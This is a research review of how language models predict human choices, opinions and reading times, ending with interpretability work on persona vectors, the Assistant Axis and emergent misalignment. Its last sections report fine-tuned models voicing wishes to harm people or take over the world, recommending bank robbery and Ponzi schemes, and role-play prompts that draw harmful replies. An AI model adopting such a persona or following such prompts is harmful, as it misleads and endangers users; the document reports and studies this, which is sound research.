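Larger models did not always do better. Google's tuned 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model did no better than the 12-billion one, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama base model scored lower than the 8-billion one.

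The steep rise among tuned models may partly reflect how *SimBench* obtained their answers. *SimBench* used the probabilities of the letters labeling the options for base models, but asked tuned models to write out percentages. A very small model may do this badly regardless of how much information about people it contains.

More reasoning before answering made little difference. The score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 27.8 to 29.0 with more reasoning effort, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it could reason first. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered its score from 34.6 to 33.1. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that deliberate reasoning makes the predictions too rational, since people often answer by rule of thumb.

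The best models were most accurate on ordinary survey questions about opinions and less accurate on choices such as gambles and moral dilemmas. They often did worse than a uniform guess on questions about manipulating others, belief in conspiracies, and how funny a joke is. The researchers attribute this to post-training, which discourages models from expressing such attitudes. That could explain the results for manipulation and conspiracies, but it fits those for jokes less well.

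Models also predicted the responses of particular groups less accurately than those of the whole population. The drop was 1.2 points for groups defined by gender and 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice. These figures probably overstate the usual drop, because the researchers chose questions on which groups differed most.

Instruction tuning improved predictions of human responses on questions where people agreed, but worsened them where people were divided. Across 13 pairs of base and tuned models, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions that nearly everyone answered the same way. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at a normalised entropy of about 0.8 (0 means complete agreement and 1 an even split). For a yes–no question, 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24.

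### Why the studies disagree about post-training

Binz and colleagues found that post-training makes predictions worse, yet on *SimBench* the largest tuned Qwen2.5 model scored twice as high as its base model. Much of the conflict comes from the scoring. Binz and colleagues used the probability that a model gives to the response itself. *SimBench* did this only for base models and had tuned models write their predictions as percentages. When *SimBench* also scored tuned models by probability, every one it tested did much worse than with written percentages, and many scored far below zero.

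A tuned model may therefore be able to estimate how people's answers are split even when its own answers don't reflect that split. The probability it gives to "yes" partly reflects how it would answer, while a written estimate of 70% describes other people. Similarly, someone who is sure how to vote can still estimate how many neighbours will vote the other way.

The difference in scoring also affects *SimBench*'s estimate that instruction tuning adds 6.5 points directly, perhaps because tuned models follow instructions better, and subtracts 1.7 points by making predictions too concentrated. *SimBench* obtained answers differently from base and tuned models, so some of the 6.5 points may come from asking for percentages rather than from the tuning.

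The tasks also differ. *SimBench* consists of single questions, while Psych-201 contains whole sessions in which people react to what has already happened. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, show that this difference matters. They compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 decisions that people made in repeated games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and cooperation. The base model's probabilities correlated more strongly with people's choices in 213 of 235 comparisons.

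The result reversed for games that people played only once, where post-trained models predicted better in 57 of 71 comparisons, and for simple gambles, where they did so in 62 of 90. In the repeated bargaining games, post-trained models predicted the first round better in 61 of 93 comparisons, but base models predicted the later rounds better in 82 of 86. Shapira and colleagues used the same games and scoring throughout, so scoring can't explain this change.

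The researchers conclude that post-trained models predict what people ought to do. In the one-off games, people's choices correlated at .62 with the Nash equilibrium, the outcome in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. Post-trained models' predictions were closer to that equilibrium than base models' were. In games with several rounds, people also retaliate, bluff and return favours, and base models predict this behaviour better than post-trained models do.

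Another possible explanation is that post-trained models make poorer use of long records, whatever they contain. Researchers could test this with long games in which people keep to the standard solution. If post-trained models still did worse, norms could not be the whole explanation.

The advantage of base models in repeated games was larger in bigger models. In bargaining, the typical difference in correlation grew from 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. In *SimBench*, by contrast, tuning was more helpful in large models, so whether post-training hurts prediction more as models get larger depends on the task and the scoring. Asking tuned models to write percentages for each response in Psych-201 would show how much of the disagreement remains when both studies use the same method.

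### Training a model to predict people

Further training can also make a model better at predicting human responses if that is the training objective. Binz and colleagues showed this in 2025 with Centaur, which they made by training Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained new ones, equal to 0.15% of the total, to make people's recorded choices more probable.

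Centaur predicted the choices of participants it had not seen better than Llama did in every experiment. It also beat specialised psychological models, such as equations for how people learn from rewards, in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them. Centaur kept its advantage when the researchers changed a task's story from spaceships to magic carpets, or added a third option to a two-option task. It also did better on logical reasoning, which the researchers had left out of the training data, with an average negative log-likelihood of 1.65 compared with 1.92 for Llama (lower is better).

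The larger Psych-201 dataset later provided more new tasks, on which Binz and colleagues report an average gain of d = 0.28 (standard error 0.10). The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain. It also shows that the losses described above come from what developers train assistants to do, not from further training itself.

*SimBench* reports more mixed results. Centaur scored 8.5, compared with 1.2 for the Llama base model and 16.6 for Meta's instruction-tuned version. Among models with 8 billion parameters, a smaller version of Centaur scored 14.5, compared with 4.1 for the base model and about zero for the instruction-tuned one. Training on laboratory experiments therefore improved predictions of how groups answer at both sizes, but it beat general instruction tuning only in the smaller model.

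### Prediction without a human-like process

The 2025 paper presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the human mind. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that a model can predict human behaviour well without explaining it. They also argue that Centaur has not been severely tested and lacks the basic limits of human cognition.

The clearest example is memory. Most people can repeat a list of only about seven digits, and they tend to lose some items before others. According to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, Centaur predicted people well on lists of the lengths tested, but could itself repeat lists of up to 64 items perfectly, and beyond its limit it lost the whole list at once. O'Grady (2025) reports in *Science* that critics also pointed to superhuman reaction times. A language model can read the list again in its input,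 so it doesn't need anything like human short-term memory. It can learn how often people fail at the lengths in its training data without having the limit that makes them fail.

*SimBench* and Psych-201 would reveal this kind of difference only if they included lists long enough to separate the two explanations. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur predicts behaviour well, but argues that neither this success nor a resemblance between its activations and brain scans shows a human-like mechanism. Several other kinds of network show a similar resemblance without training on the tasks. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) concludes that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour that leaves out cognition.

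Accurate predictions can still help researchers find an explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had rated. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert in a tie. Binz and colleagues then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not. In these cases, people chose the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers replaced the rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, and the new rule predicted people's choices as well as Centaur did. Nobody had shown, however, that Centaur itself uses this rule.

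### Predicting the next choice and making one

A model can accurately predict a person's next choice and still behave quite differently from that person when it makes the choices itself. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a task in which one of two options pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swap. People learn to switch after several disappointing results.

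Suppose a person changes option only 5 times in 100 choices. The rule "same as last time" would predict about 95 of those choices correctly, because each prediction uses the person's actual previous choice. But if the rule generated its own choices, it would never switch. A process can therefore score well at predicting the next choice without producing the behaviour the experiment was designed to study.

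Namazova and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in Centaur. It predicted choices better than Llama when it could see the record of another player. When it had to continue from its own choices, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never did. Llama was the worse predictor but adapted in a more human-like way. (The record came from a simple learning rule and not from people, so this part tests Centaur against a stand-in for human behaviour.)

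They also used a task in which people try the less familiar option more often when they have many choices left. Centaur did not show this effect. The 2025 paper had reported that Centaur explored in a similar way to people on the same task and scored 54.1 on average, close to people's 52.8. The two findings about exploration conflict, and the two groups measured exploration differently. The similar average scores are compatible with the later result, because two players can earn the same amount through different patterns of choice.

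Centaur is meant to act like a participant, so all these tests of it concern simulation. As explained earlier, skill at simulation is weak evidence about an assistant's default behaviour. When Binz and colleagues call post-trained models "less human-like", they mean that these models assign less probability to what people did. This doesn't show that the Assistant's own choices have moved away from people's, which would take experiments in which the Assistant chooses for itself, like those in the earlier sections.

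Accurate prediction can even lead a model to act unlike people. In the earlier game of guessing two-thirds of the average, a model that predicted people's guesses perfectly and used that prediction to win would guess well below most of them. Researchers could misjudge how well it understands people if they saw only its guess, or how it would play if they saw only its prediction. To find out whether models that predict people better also play more like them, researchers would have to test the same models on both tasks.

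## How human-likeness changes with model size and training compute

The clearest evidence about size and compute comes from series of models trained on the same text that differ only in size and training length. In one such series, models predicted people's recorded choices and opinions better as compute grew. But larger models have often been worse at predicting how long people take to read a word.

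### A scaling law for predicting people

Ziems and colleagues tested their 85 controlled models on three tasks. The first was the World Values Survey test described earlier. In the second, based on Psych-101, the model had to predict a participant's next choice from their previous choices and rewards. The third used data from Americans' Changing Lives, which surveyed the same people six times between 1986 and 2019. The model had to predict a person's 2019 answer from their earlier answers, such as how often they attended religious services or phoned friends.

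At each compute budget, the researchers looked for the best balance between model size and amount of text, and used only those models to fit the law

log(loss) = slope × log(compute) + constant

Loss is the model's error, measured by KL divergence for opinions and negative log-likelihood for the other two tasks. Because the logarithm of loss is linear in the logarithm of compute, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor. With a slope of −0.25, that factor is 10<sup>−0.25</sup>, or about 0.56, so each tenfold increase removes about 44% of the remaining error.

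The line fitted well on all three tasks, accounting for 97% of the variation in loss for behaviour (r² = 0.97), 88% for the life-course forecasts and 85% for opinions. These figures measure how regular the improvement was, not how fast. Each line is also based on far fewer than 85 points, because the fit uses only the best-balanced model at each compute budget.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with psychology. In one Psych-101 experiment, participants press T, Y, P or Z to choose among four options. A very weak model might assign probability to other letters, and it would improve just by learning that only these four appear. The smallest compute budget, 10<sup>18</sup> operations, is low enough for this to matter.

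Accuracy on the life-course forecasts improves regularly but slowly with compute. The researchers also tested 35 existing models, and the most accurate, Yi 1.5 34B, predicted 65% of the 2019 answers. Ziems and colleagues estimate that reaching 70% would require over 1,000 times more compute, and that accuracy would level off at 77% even if the trend continued.

That ceiling is doubtful. The researchers fitted a straight line between loss and accuracy, on which a fall of 0.36 in loss adds 5 percentage points of accuracy. Yi's loss was 0.9, so extending the line to zero loss gives an accuracy of about 77%. But a loss of zero means the model gave every real answer a probability of 100%, so its accuracy would also be 100%. The relationship therefore can't stay linear all the way to zero loss, and the real ceiling depends on how predictable people's lives are, which this calculation doesn't measure.

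### Populations with little text about them

For the 35 existing models, Ziems and colleagues compared accuracy with general ability, the single number they had calculated from benchmark scores. General ability explained 60% of the differences in how well the models predicted Canadian opinions, but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan.

The likely reason is that some places are written about more than others. In a sample of one billion tokens from the web text used to train the 85 models, the names of large Canadian cities appeared 27,107 times, compared with 3,627 times for Pakistan's and 761 for Myanmar's. The more often a region's cities appeared, the more closely the models' accuracy in simulating its opinions followed their general ability (r = 0.7). The paper lists counts for only eight regions, so the size of this correlation is uncertain.

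Ziems and colleagues conclude that scaling will work poorly for under-represented populations. But in their own controlled models, loss on the Myanmar questions fell steeply and regularly as compute grew (slope −0.25, r² = 0.9). Both results can be true. In the controlled series, more compute meant more training on the same mix of web pages, including the few about Myanmar. Developers can also raise benchmark scores by adding mathematics, code or invented textbook material, none of which covers opinion in Myanmar. Whether simulations of Myanmar improve would then depend on what data developers use the extra compute to train on.

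Even for Canada, accuracy in predicting opinions was more closely related to some abilities than to others. It correlated most strongly with scores on tests of common sense (0.73 and 0.78) and least strongly with scores on programming (0.38) and multi-step reasoning (0.42). A model that improves mainly at programming may therefore become only slightly better at predicting what Canadians think.

### Experiments where scale did not help

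Ziems and colleagues expect that scale alone will not improve predictions in at least a third of the Psych-101 experiments they tested. They count one experiment where loss did not fall as compute grew, and seven where loss was a poor guide to accuracy, so a lower loss gave little reason to expect more correct predictions.

The second kind is less serious than it sounds. If a model raises the probability of a person's actual choice from 55% to 65%, its loss falls but its accuracy stays the same, because it already ranked that choice first. In an experiment on learning new tasks without forgetting old ones, compute explained 82% of the variation in loss, but loss explained only 8% of the variation in accuracy. Someone estimating how often people make each choice would still benefit from the larger model. Six experiments showed no statistically significant improvement in loss.

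The experiment with no improvement involved correlated rewards. Participants chose repeatedly among several options whose payoffs were related, so they could learn about one option by trying another. If payoffs rise from left to right, for example, a good result in the middle is a reason to try the right-hand side. Ziems and colleagues suggest that people and models use different shortcuts to find these patterns. The failure may be limited to small models, though. Among the 35 existing models, most of them much more powerful than the controlled ones, the more able models predicted people better on this task, and general ability explained 36% of the differences.

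The evidence on risk aversion is also mixed. Two of the experiments tested how people choose between gambles. General ability explained 46% of the differences between models in the first, but only 12% in the second, which was not statistically significant. The researchers point out that a person's attitude to risk can change from one session to the next, which limits how well any model can predict it. Their conclusion that scale doesn't improve predictions of risk aversion rests mainly on the second experiment.

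Ziems and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on Psych-101 to check whether the models had merely failed to understand the task from the prompt. They compared the largest and smallest models on five of the experiments that had scaled badly and two that had scaled well. The largest models were significantly better on the two that had scaled well, and also better on one of the other five, a study of how patience affects people's willingness to try unfamiliar options. Its participants were psychology students in Arizona, and the researchers think the models had previously failed because these students were unlike the people in their training text.

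The largest models had no significant advantage on the remaining four experiments, which included correlated rewards and the second set of gambles. This makes a problem with the prompt less likely. However, the test set contained only 520 transcripts across all experiments, so a small advantage on any one of them could have gone unnoticed. The largest models had 8 billion parameters, so it is also unclear whether much larger ones would do better.

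### Can 83 times more compute perfect a simulation?

The lowest KL divergence that any existing model achieved for Myanmar was 0.48. Ziems and colleagues estimate that it would approach zero with as little as 83 times more compute. They divide the remaining divergence by the slope and convert the result from a logarithm:

10<sup>0.48 / 0.25</sup> = 10<sup>1.92</sup> ≈ 83

This assumes that the divergence itself falls by 0.25 with every tenfold increase in compute, along a straight line that reaches zero. The same line would go below zero at 100 times more compute, but KL divergence can't be negative. It also isn't the law that the researchers set out, in which the logarithm of the loss falls in a straight line. Under that law, 83 times more compute would multiply the divergence by

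83<sup>−0.25</sup> ≈ 0.33

and reduce it from 0.48 to about 0.16. More compute would always reduce it further, but it would never reach zero. To get down to 0.02, the divergence of model A in the earlier example, would take about 330,000 times more compute.

The survey data set a limit too. Some groups may have had as few as 30 respondents on a question, and 30 people rarely divide in exactly the same proportions as the population they come from. Even a perfect prediction for that population would differ from the sample by about 0.05 on average if the question had four options. (The usual approximation is the number of options minus one, divided by twice the number of respondents.)

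The calculation also combines a starting point from the existing models with a slope from the much smaller controlled ones. By a common rule of thumb, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For Yi 1.5 34B, trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, this gives about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or about 7,000 times the largest controlled budget. Ziems and colleagues cite a case where extending a scaling law by a factor of 300 gave an error of only 0.2%, but they advise readers to treat their own extrapolations as rough magnitudes. The Myanmar trend gives reason to expect that simulations will improve, but not that they will soon be exact.

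A similar estimate for behaviour has a similar problem. On one task about balancing familiar options against unfamiliar ones, the best model predicted 72% of people's choices. Ziems and colleagues calculate that 40 times more compute would raise this to 90%, which would require a loss of 0.2. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the model would have to give people's actual choices a typical probability of 82%. Whether 90% is possible depends on how often people pick an option almost at random to see what happens, as they sometimes do on such tasks, because more compute can't make random choices predictable.

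### Why larger models predicted reading times worse

The best-known evidence that larger models become less human-like comes from reading. People slow down at unexpected words, and a language model provides a measure of how unexpected each word is. Its surprisal is

S(word) = −log P(word | all the words before it)

Surprisal is the negative log-likelihood described earlier, applied to the next word. Researchers use the model's surprisal as a stand-in for the reader's and check whether it helps predict where people slow down.

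Better language models used to give better predictions of human reading times. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found that among larger models, the better ones gave worse predictions. They tested 17 models from three families, with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters, on reading times from 181 people who read ten stories at their own pace and eye-tracking data from ten people who read newspaper editorials. They first predicted reading times from simple facts such as word length and position in the sentence, and then measured how much adding surprisal improved the prediction.

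In every family, on both datasets, each model helped less than the next smaller one. The trend was statistically significant in five of the six comparisons.

Oh and Schuler then found that the largest errors came from names, other nouns and adjectives, which people read more slowly than the larger models' surprisal predicted. After "Elvis", a large model gives "Presley" a probability close to 1, so the word's surprisal is close to zero. People take longer over names than over ordinary phrases such as "a singer", perhaps because a name brings more to mind. For these kinds of words, the smallest and largest models typically differed by more than 2 bits of surprisal, which means the largest gave the words over four times the probability on average.

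This also caused errors at easier words. Surprisal was lower overall for the larger models, so the equations needed a larger multiplier to match real reading times. They then predicted too long a pause at words such as "might" and "and", where surprisal was about the same for models of all sizes.

The proposed cause of large models' poor fit to human reading times is that they predict rare words too well. They are trained on far more text than any person could read, so they can predict a name or technical term that surprises most readers. Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, varied both the size of the models and the amount of training. Surprisal from most models of a modern size predicted reading times best after about two billion training tokens, and less well with further training. Oh attributes the poor fit of large models mainly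 to their huge amount of training data, but also finds that a model needs a certain size to match readers' expectations at all.

*A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the decline remained when researchers removed the test passages from the training text. This suggests that the decline did not occur simply because the models had already seen those passages.

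### Readers who rely on the last word or two

Michaelov and Levy (2026) offer another explanation in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*. They think reading speed depends mostly on simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the previous word. A model learns these statistics early in training. The subtler ones it learns later improve its predictions of text but make it less like a person reading quickly.

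One of their arguments is that readers have little time to combine a new word with everything that came before it. People usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and the brain has to start planning the next eye movement before that time is up.

To test the idea, Michaelov and Levy calculated surprisal directly from counts of word sequences in six collections of text, the largest with trillions of tokens. Surprisal based on single words or pairs of words matched reading times most closely, and larger collections did not make the match worse. Surprisal based on sequences of three or more words matched less closely and tended to get worse with more text. They then followed three families of language models through training. The more a model's surprisal resembled these simple counts, the more closely it matched reading times, both for short passages and for a whole novel. In the Pythia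 family, both the resemblance to simple counts and the match to reading times peaked at about two billion training tokens, the point Oh had identified.

Many things change as a model trains, so two measures can peak at the same time without one causing the other. The direct counts are stronger evidence because they involve no language model and still favour short sequences.

Other measures of how people process language show the opposite trend. Michaelov and Levy cite Michaelov and Bergen (2026), who found that better language models were better at predicting the N400, a brain response that occurs about 300 to 500 milliseconds after a person encounters a word. Improving a language model can therefore bring it closer to one human response to a word and further from another, so it would be too broad to claim that large models process language less like people.

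### Does the decline hold for other texts?

Zhu and colleagues trained Chinese models of five sizes, from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on the same 30 billion tokens. They compared the models' surprisal with the eye movements of people reading a detective novel, news reports and short encyclopedia-style passages. The table shows how much surprisal improved predictions of the total time readers spent on each word. Higher numbers mean greater improvement, but they depend on the amount of data, so they can only be compared within a row.

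| Text | 14M | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

For the novel, larger models were consistently better, while for the news reports, a medium-sized model was best. For the encyclopedia passages, the largest model was by far the worst, although that comparison rests on only about 1,800 words. All the rows use the same five models, so differences in model design or training data can't explain why the trends differ.

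Michaelov and Levy's account explains part of this. For the news and encyclopedia texts, models became worse at predicting reading times as their surprisal moved away from word counts. For the novel, the largest model's surprisal moved just as far from the counts as it did for the news, but the model lost only 3% of its best score for total reading time, compared with 24% for the news. Genre might matter, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Michaelov and Levy found their pattern among people reading a novel in English.

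The result also depends on the measure of reading time. For the news reports, the largest model was 42% worse than the smallest at predicting how long people's eyes first rested on a word, but slightly better at predicting the total time they spent on it. This may be because the first glance depends on simple statistics and later ones on a fuller understanding. But for the encyclopedia passages, the largest model was worse on both measures.

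English has a counterexample too. *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026) used OneStop, an eye-tracking dataset with 360 participants, the most of any dataset it considered. GPT-2 Medium consistently predicted reading times better than GPT-2 Small, which earlier work had found to be the best predictor. Two models from one family aren't enough to overturn results from 17 models, but they add to the evidence that the trend depends on what people read and how researchers measure it.

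This is consistent with the improvement on surveys and choices. Models predict survey answers from what they have learned about people, so learning more usually helps. Surprisal-based predictions of reading times use the model's expectations in place of the reader's, so they get worse when the model has learned things the reader doesn't know. A large model might still predict reading times well if researchers trained it to estimate them directly, just as some tuned models can estimate how a group will answer even though their own answers don't reflect the group's.

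### When size makes no visible difference

Some behaviour doesn't seem to change with size. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) uses 144 scenarios, written for the study and translated into seven other languages, in which a government restricts a right. In one, the authorities respond to a hurricane by putting cameras in emergency shelters and making residents wear wristbands that track their movements. Models discussed each scenario in a paragraph, and GPT-4.1 rated the response from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

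The researchers found no consistent relationship between model size and endorsement within three families: Qwen 3 (8 to 235 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (4 to 27 billion), and Mistral (12 to 123 billion). Their method can detect large changes in a model's answers, since GPT-3.5's average was 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi.

Samway and colleagues infer that these attitudes come from training data or post-training rather than from capability. That is plausible, since a developer may train models of every size towards the same values. But with only three or four sizes in each family, a gradual trend would be easy to miss. All the models were also post-trained, so the study can't show whether size would matter without post-training.

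A flat trend doesn't show how closely the models resemble people, so four students also rated 20 of the scenarios. When the models answered with a number, none of the 11 models compared differed significantly from the students. When they answered in a paragraph, nine did, and eight of those were more willing than the students to accept the restrictions. Four students are too few to represent people in general, but the comparison suggests that the form of the answer can affect how human-like a model appears more than its size does.

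This result concerns default behaviour, whereas the scaling laws and reading studies concern how well models predict people. Default behaviour does change with capability in some respects, such as more capable models making more coherent choices between outcomes. A developer who moved to a larger model in the same family might therefore find its choices more consistent but its views on human rights much the same.

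### How far these trends are from current assistants

The controlled models are tiny by current standards. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. That is 200,000 times the largest budget in the controlled series and nearly 30 times the estimate for Yi 1.5 34B. The leading models of 2026 are several generations newer than GPT-4, and their developers rarely publish training compute. The largest model in Oh and Schuler's study dates from 2022, and the largest of the Chinese models had only 1.4 billion parameters.

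The trends could continue across that gap, but there are two reasons to expect them to change. The accuracy of predictions about people's choices must level off as it nears the limit set by the randomness in those choices, and small models may be too far from that limit to show the slowdown. Developers also run out of new human writing to train on, and may replace it with material that contains less information about what people think and do.

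Post-training makes it even harder to apply these results to assistants. Ziems and colleagues used only base models for their scaling laws, 120 in all, partly because post-training tends to make predicted answers too uniform. They say their results don't predict how well reasoning models, or models that can search for information, will simulate people. As described earlier, the gap between Qwen's base and tuned models has widened over successive generations, but *SimBench* found that tuned models, when they could write their predictions as percentages, gained more from size than base models did. So even if base models become more human-like with scale, assistants could become either more or less so.

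Base models also have no default character, so we can't tell from their scaling laws whether the Assistant's own choices become more like people's. To test this directly, researchers could give base models of several sizes the same post-training. They would measure how well each model predicts a set of new human answers before and after post-training, and what the tuned models choose when nobody asks them to imitate a person. They would also need to repeat the test with different amounts of post-training, since leading developers now use far more of it than they did when most of these models appeared.

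## Evidence from inside the model

Researchers test whether a human concept describes a cause of a model's behaviour by looking for a matching state in the model's activations, then changing that state to see whether the behaviour changes too.

### From a trait to a direction

As a model processes text, it computes thousands of activations at each step. Researchers treat each set as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find a direction for sarcasm, they record the activations while the model writes sarcastic replies and ordinary ones, average each set, and subtract:

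*v* = average(sarcastic) − average(ordinary)

In an invented example with only two activations, the sarcastic replies average (3, 1) and the ordinary ones average (1, 2), so the direction is their difference, (2, −1). Multiplying each activation by the matching number in the direction and adding the results gives a score of 5 for the sarcastic average and 0 for the ordinary one.

A high score doesn't show that the direction affects anything, since a model might register sarcasm without using it. Researchers test this by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations *h* while the model is writing:

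*h*<sub>new</sub> = *h* + α*v*

In the example, setting α to 0.5 moves an ordinary state from (1, 2) to (2, 1.5), halfway to the sarcastic average. A negative α moves it the other way. If adding the direction makes the replies more sarcastic and subtracting it makes them less so, the direction is a cause of the sarcasm. Too strong a push produces nonsense, so researchers have to limit the size of α.

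Chen and colleagues (2025) automated this method for character traits and called the results persona vectors. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their procedure needs only a plain-language description of the trait. Marks and colleagues report that the vectors for evil, sycophancy and making things up each caused the matching behaviour. Prompts, examples and further training could also move a model along these vectors. The "evil" vector was partly a blend of narrower features, including psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories.

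Later researchers made ten such vectors, one for each end of each Big Five trait. These vectors don't show that models have the five-part structure that was missing from their questionnaire answers. Subtracting averages gives a direction for any two sets of text, so the method would produce ten vectors whether or not a model's default behaviour varies along five traits.

### Where the Assistant sits among other characters

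Lu and colleagues compared the activations of three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, as each played many roles. In all three, the roles varied mainly from characters such as bards and ghosts to professionals such as reviewers and consultants. The default Assistant was almost at the professional end. The Assistant Axis is the direction that separates the Assistant from the average of the other roles.

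They tested the axis with 1,100 prompts that told a model to play a character likely to help with a harmful request. Depending on the model, 65–89% of these prompts produced harmful replies. Steering towards the Assistant made such replies much less common. In Qwen and Llama, limiting how far the activations could move from the Assistant cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

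However, a persona can be far from the Assistant without having a bad character. Angels and demons were about equally far from it, but models playing demons went on to give more harmful replies than models playing angels.

The axis also affects base models. Lu and colleagues took it from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to their base versions. When the base models continued "My job is to", they wrote more often as therapists or consultants and less often about a religious purpose. When they described themselves, both listed more agreeable traits. But Gemma's descriptions also became less extraverted and less neurotic, while Llama's became less open, so the axis corresponds to a different mix of Big Five traits in the two models.

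This supports the persona selection model's claim that post-training builds on characters the base model already had. It is weaker evidence that the axis would stand out in a base model by itself, because the researchers first found it in tuned models. They analysed Gemma's base version separately and found nearly the same main directions, but the text it processed came from the tuned version.

### How training on bad code spreads

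Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered emergent misalignment by training GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. When asked about unrelated subjects, the model then sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the misalignment appeared in 20% of answers to eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked for their interesting results, but in only 6% of answers to 48 questions chosen in advance.

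Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on good advice did not have this effect.

To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The autoencoder learns these features from the activations, and researchers name them afterwards by looking at the text that activates them. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training, and steered GPT-4o with each one.

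A feature called the "toxic persona" had the strongest effect. In ordinary text, it is active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Its activity also separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones.

### Why a character explains the spread

Training a language model to write insecure code also changes its advice about money, because a character trait connects the two. If writing insecure code were a separate habit, the advice would stay the same. According to the persona selection model, training on such code makes a malicious character more probable, and the language model adopts that character's other behaviour too. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism.

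Marks and colleagues describe experiments that help distinguish these explanations. The training data contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it. The model got the same practice at writing insecure code, yet the misalignment did not spread. The trait explanation predicts this, since writing insecure code on request isn't malicious.

Wang and colleagues also took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and retrained it on correct health advice. After 35 steps, only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned, but it was still more likely to write insecure code than a model retrained on secure code. The original training had therefore changed something general, which unrelated good advice could reverse, and also a narrower coding habit.

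"Evil" is too broad a name for the general change. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce errors. A model acting as a villain and one acting as a satirist might both recommend robbing a bank but behave differently on other questions. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could have very different mixtures of these behaviours.

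Further evidence supports the idea that these characters come from pre-training. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered four open models with single features and produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. However, researchers would have to train a model without such stories to show that the stories created the features.

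### Size and post-training

Emergent misalignment is the only finding here with a systematic comparison across model sizes. Schreiber and Goldstein tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described a confrontation with a gun.

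Of the open models, the two largest post-trained ones, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, were the only ones that became misaligned in both training runs. Three others did so in one run. Across all 13 models, the size of the effect correlated with the number of parameters (*r* = .67).

Other studies suggest that the training data matters too. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with only 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study of medical advice in which Qwen3-32B was misaligned in about 42% of cases and the 8-billion-parameter version in 0–9%. They also cite a study of smaller models that found the opposite trend, though the result was not statistically significant. If misalignment does spread more in larger models, the reason may be that they have a more connected idea of character, or that they learn more from the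 same examples.

The timing of misalignment raises a difficulty for the trait explanation. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last point before misalignment appeared. If the character helps a model write the bad code, one might expect the character to appear earlier. It may appear earlier inside the model. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature was more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though their tests found no misaligned answers.

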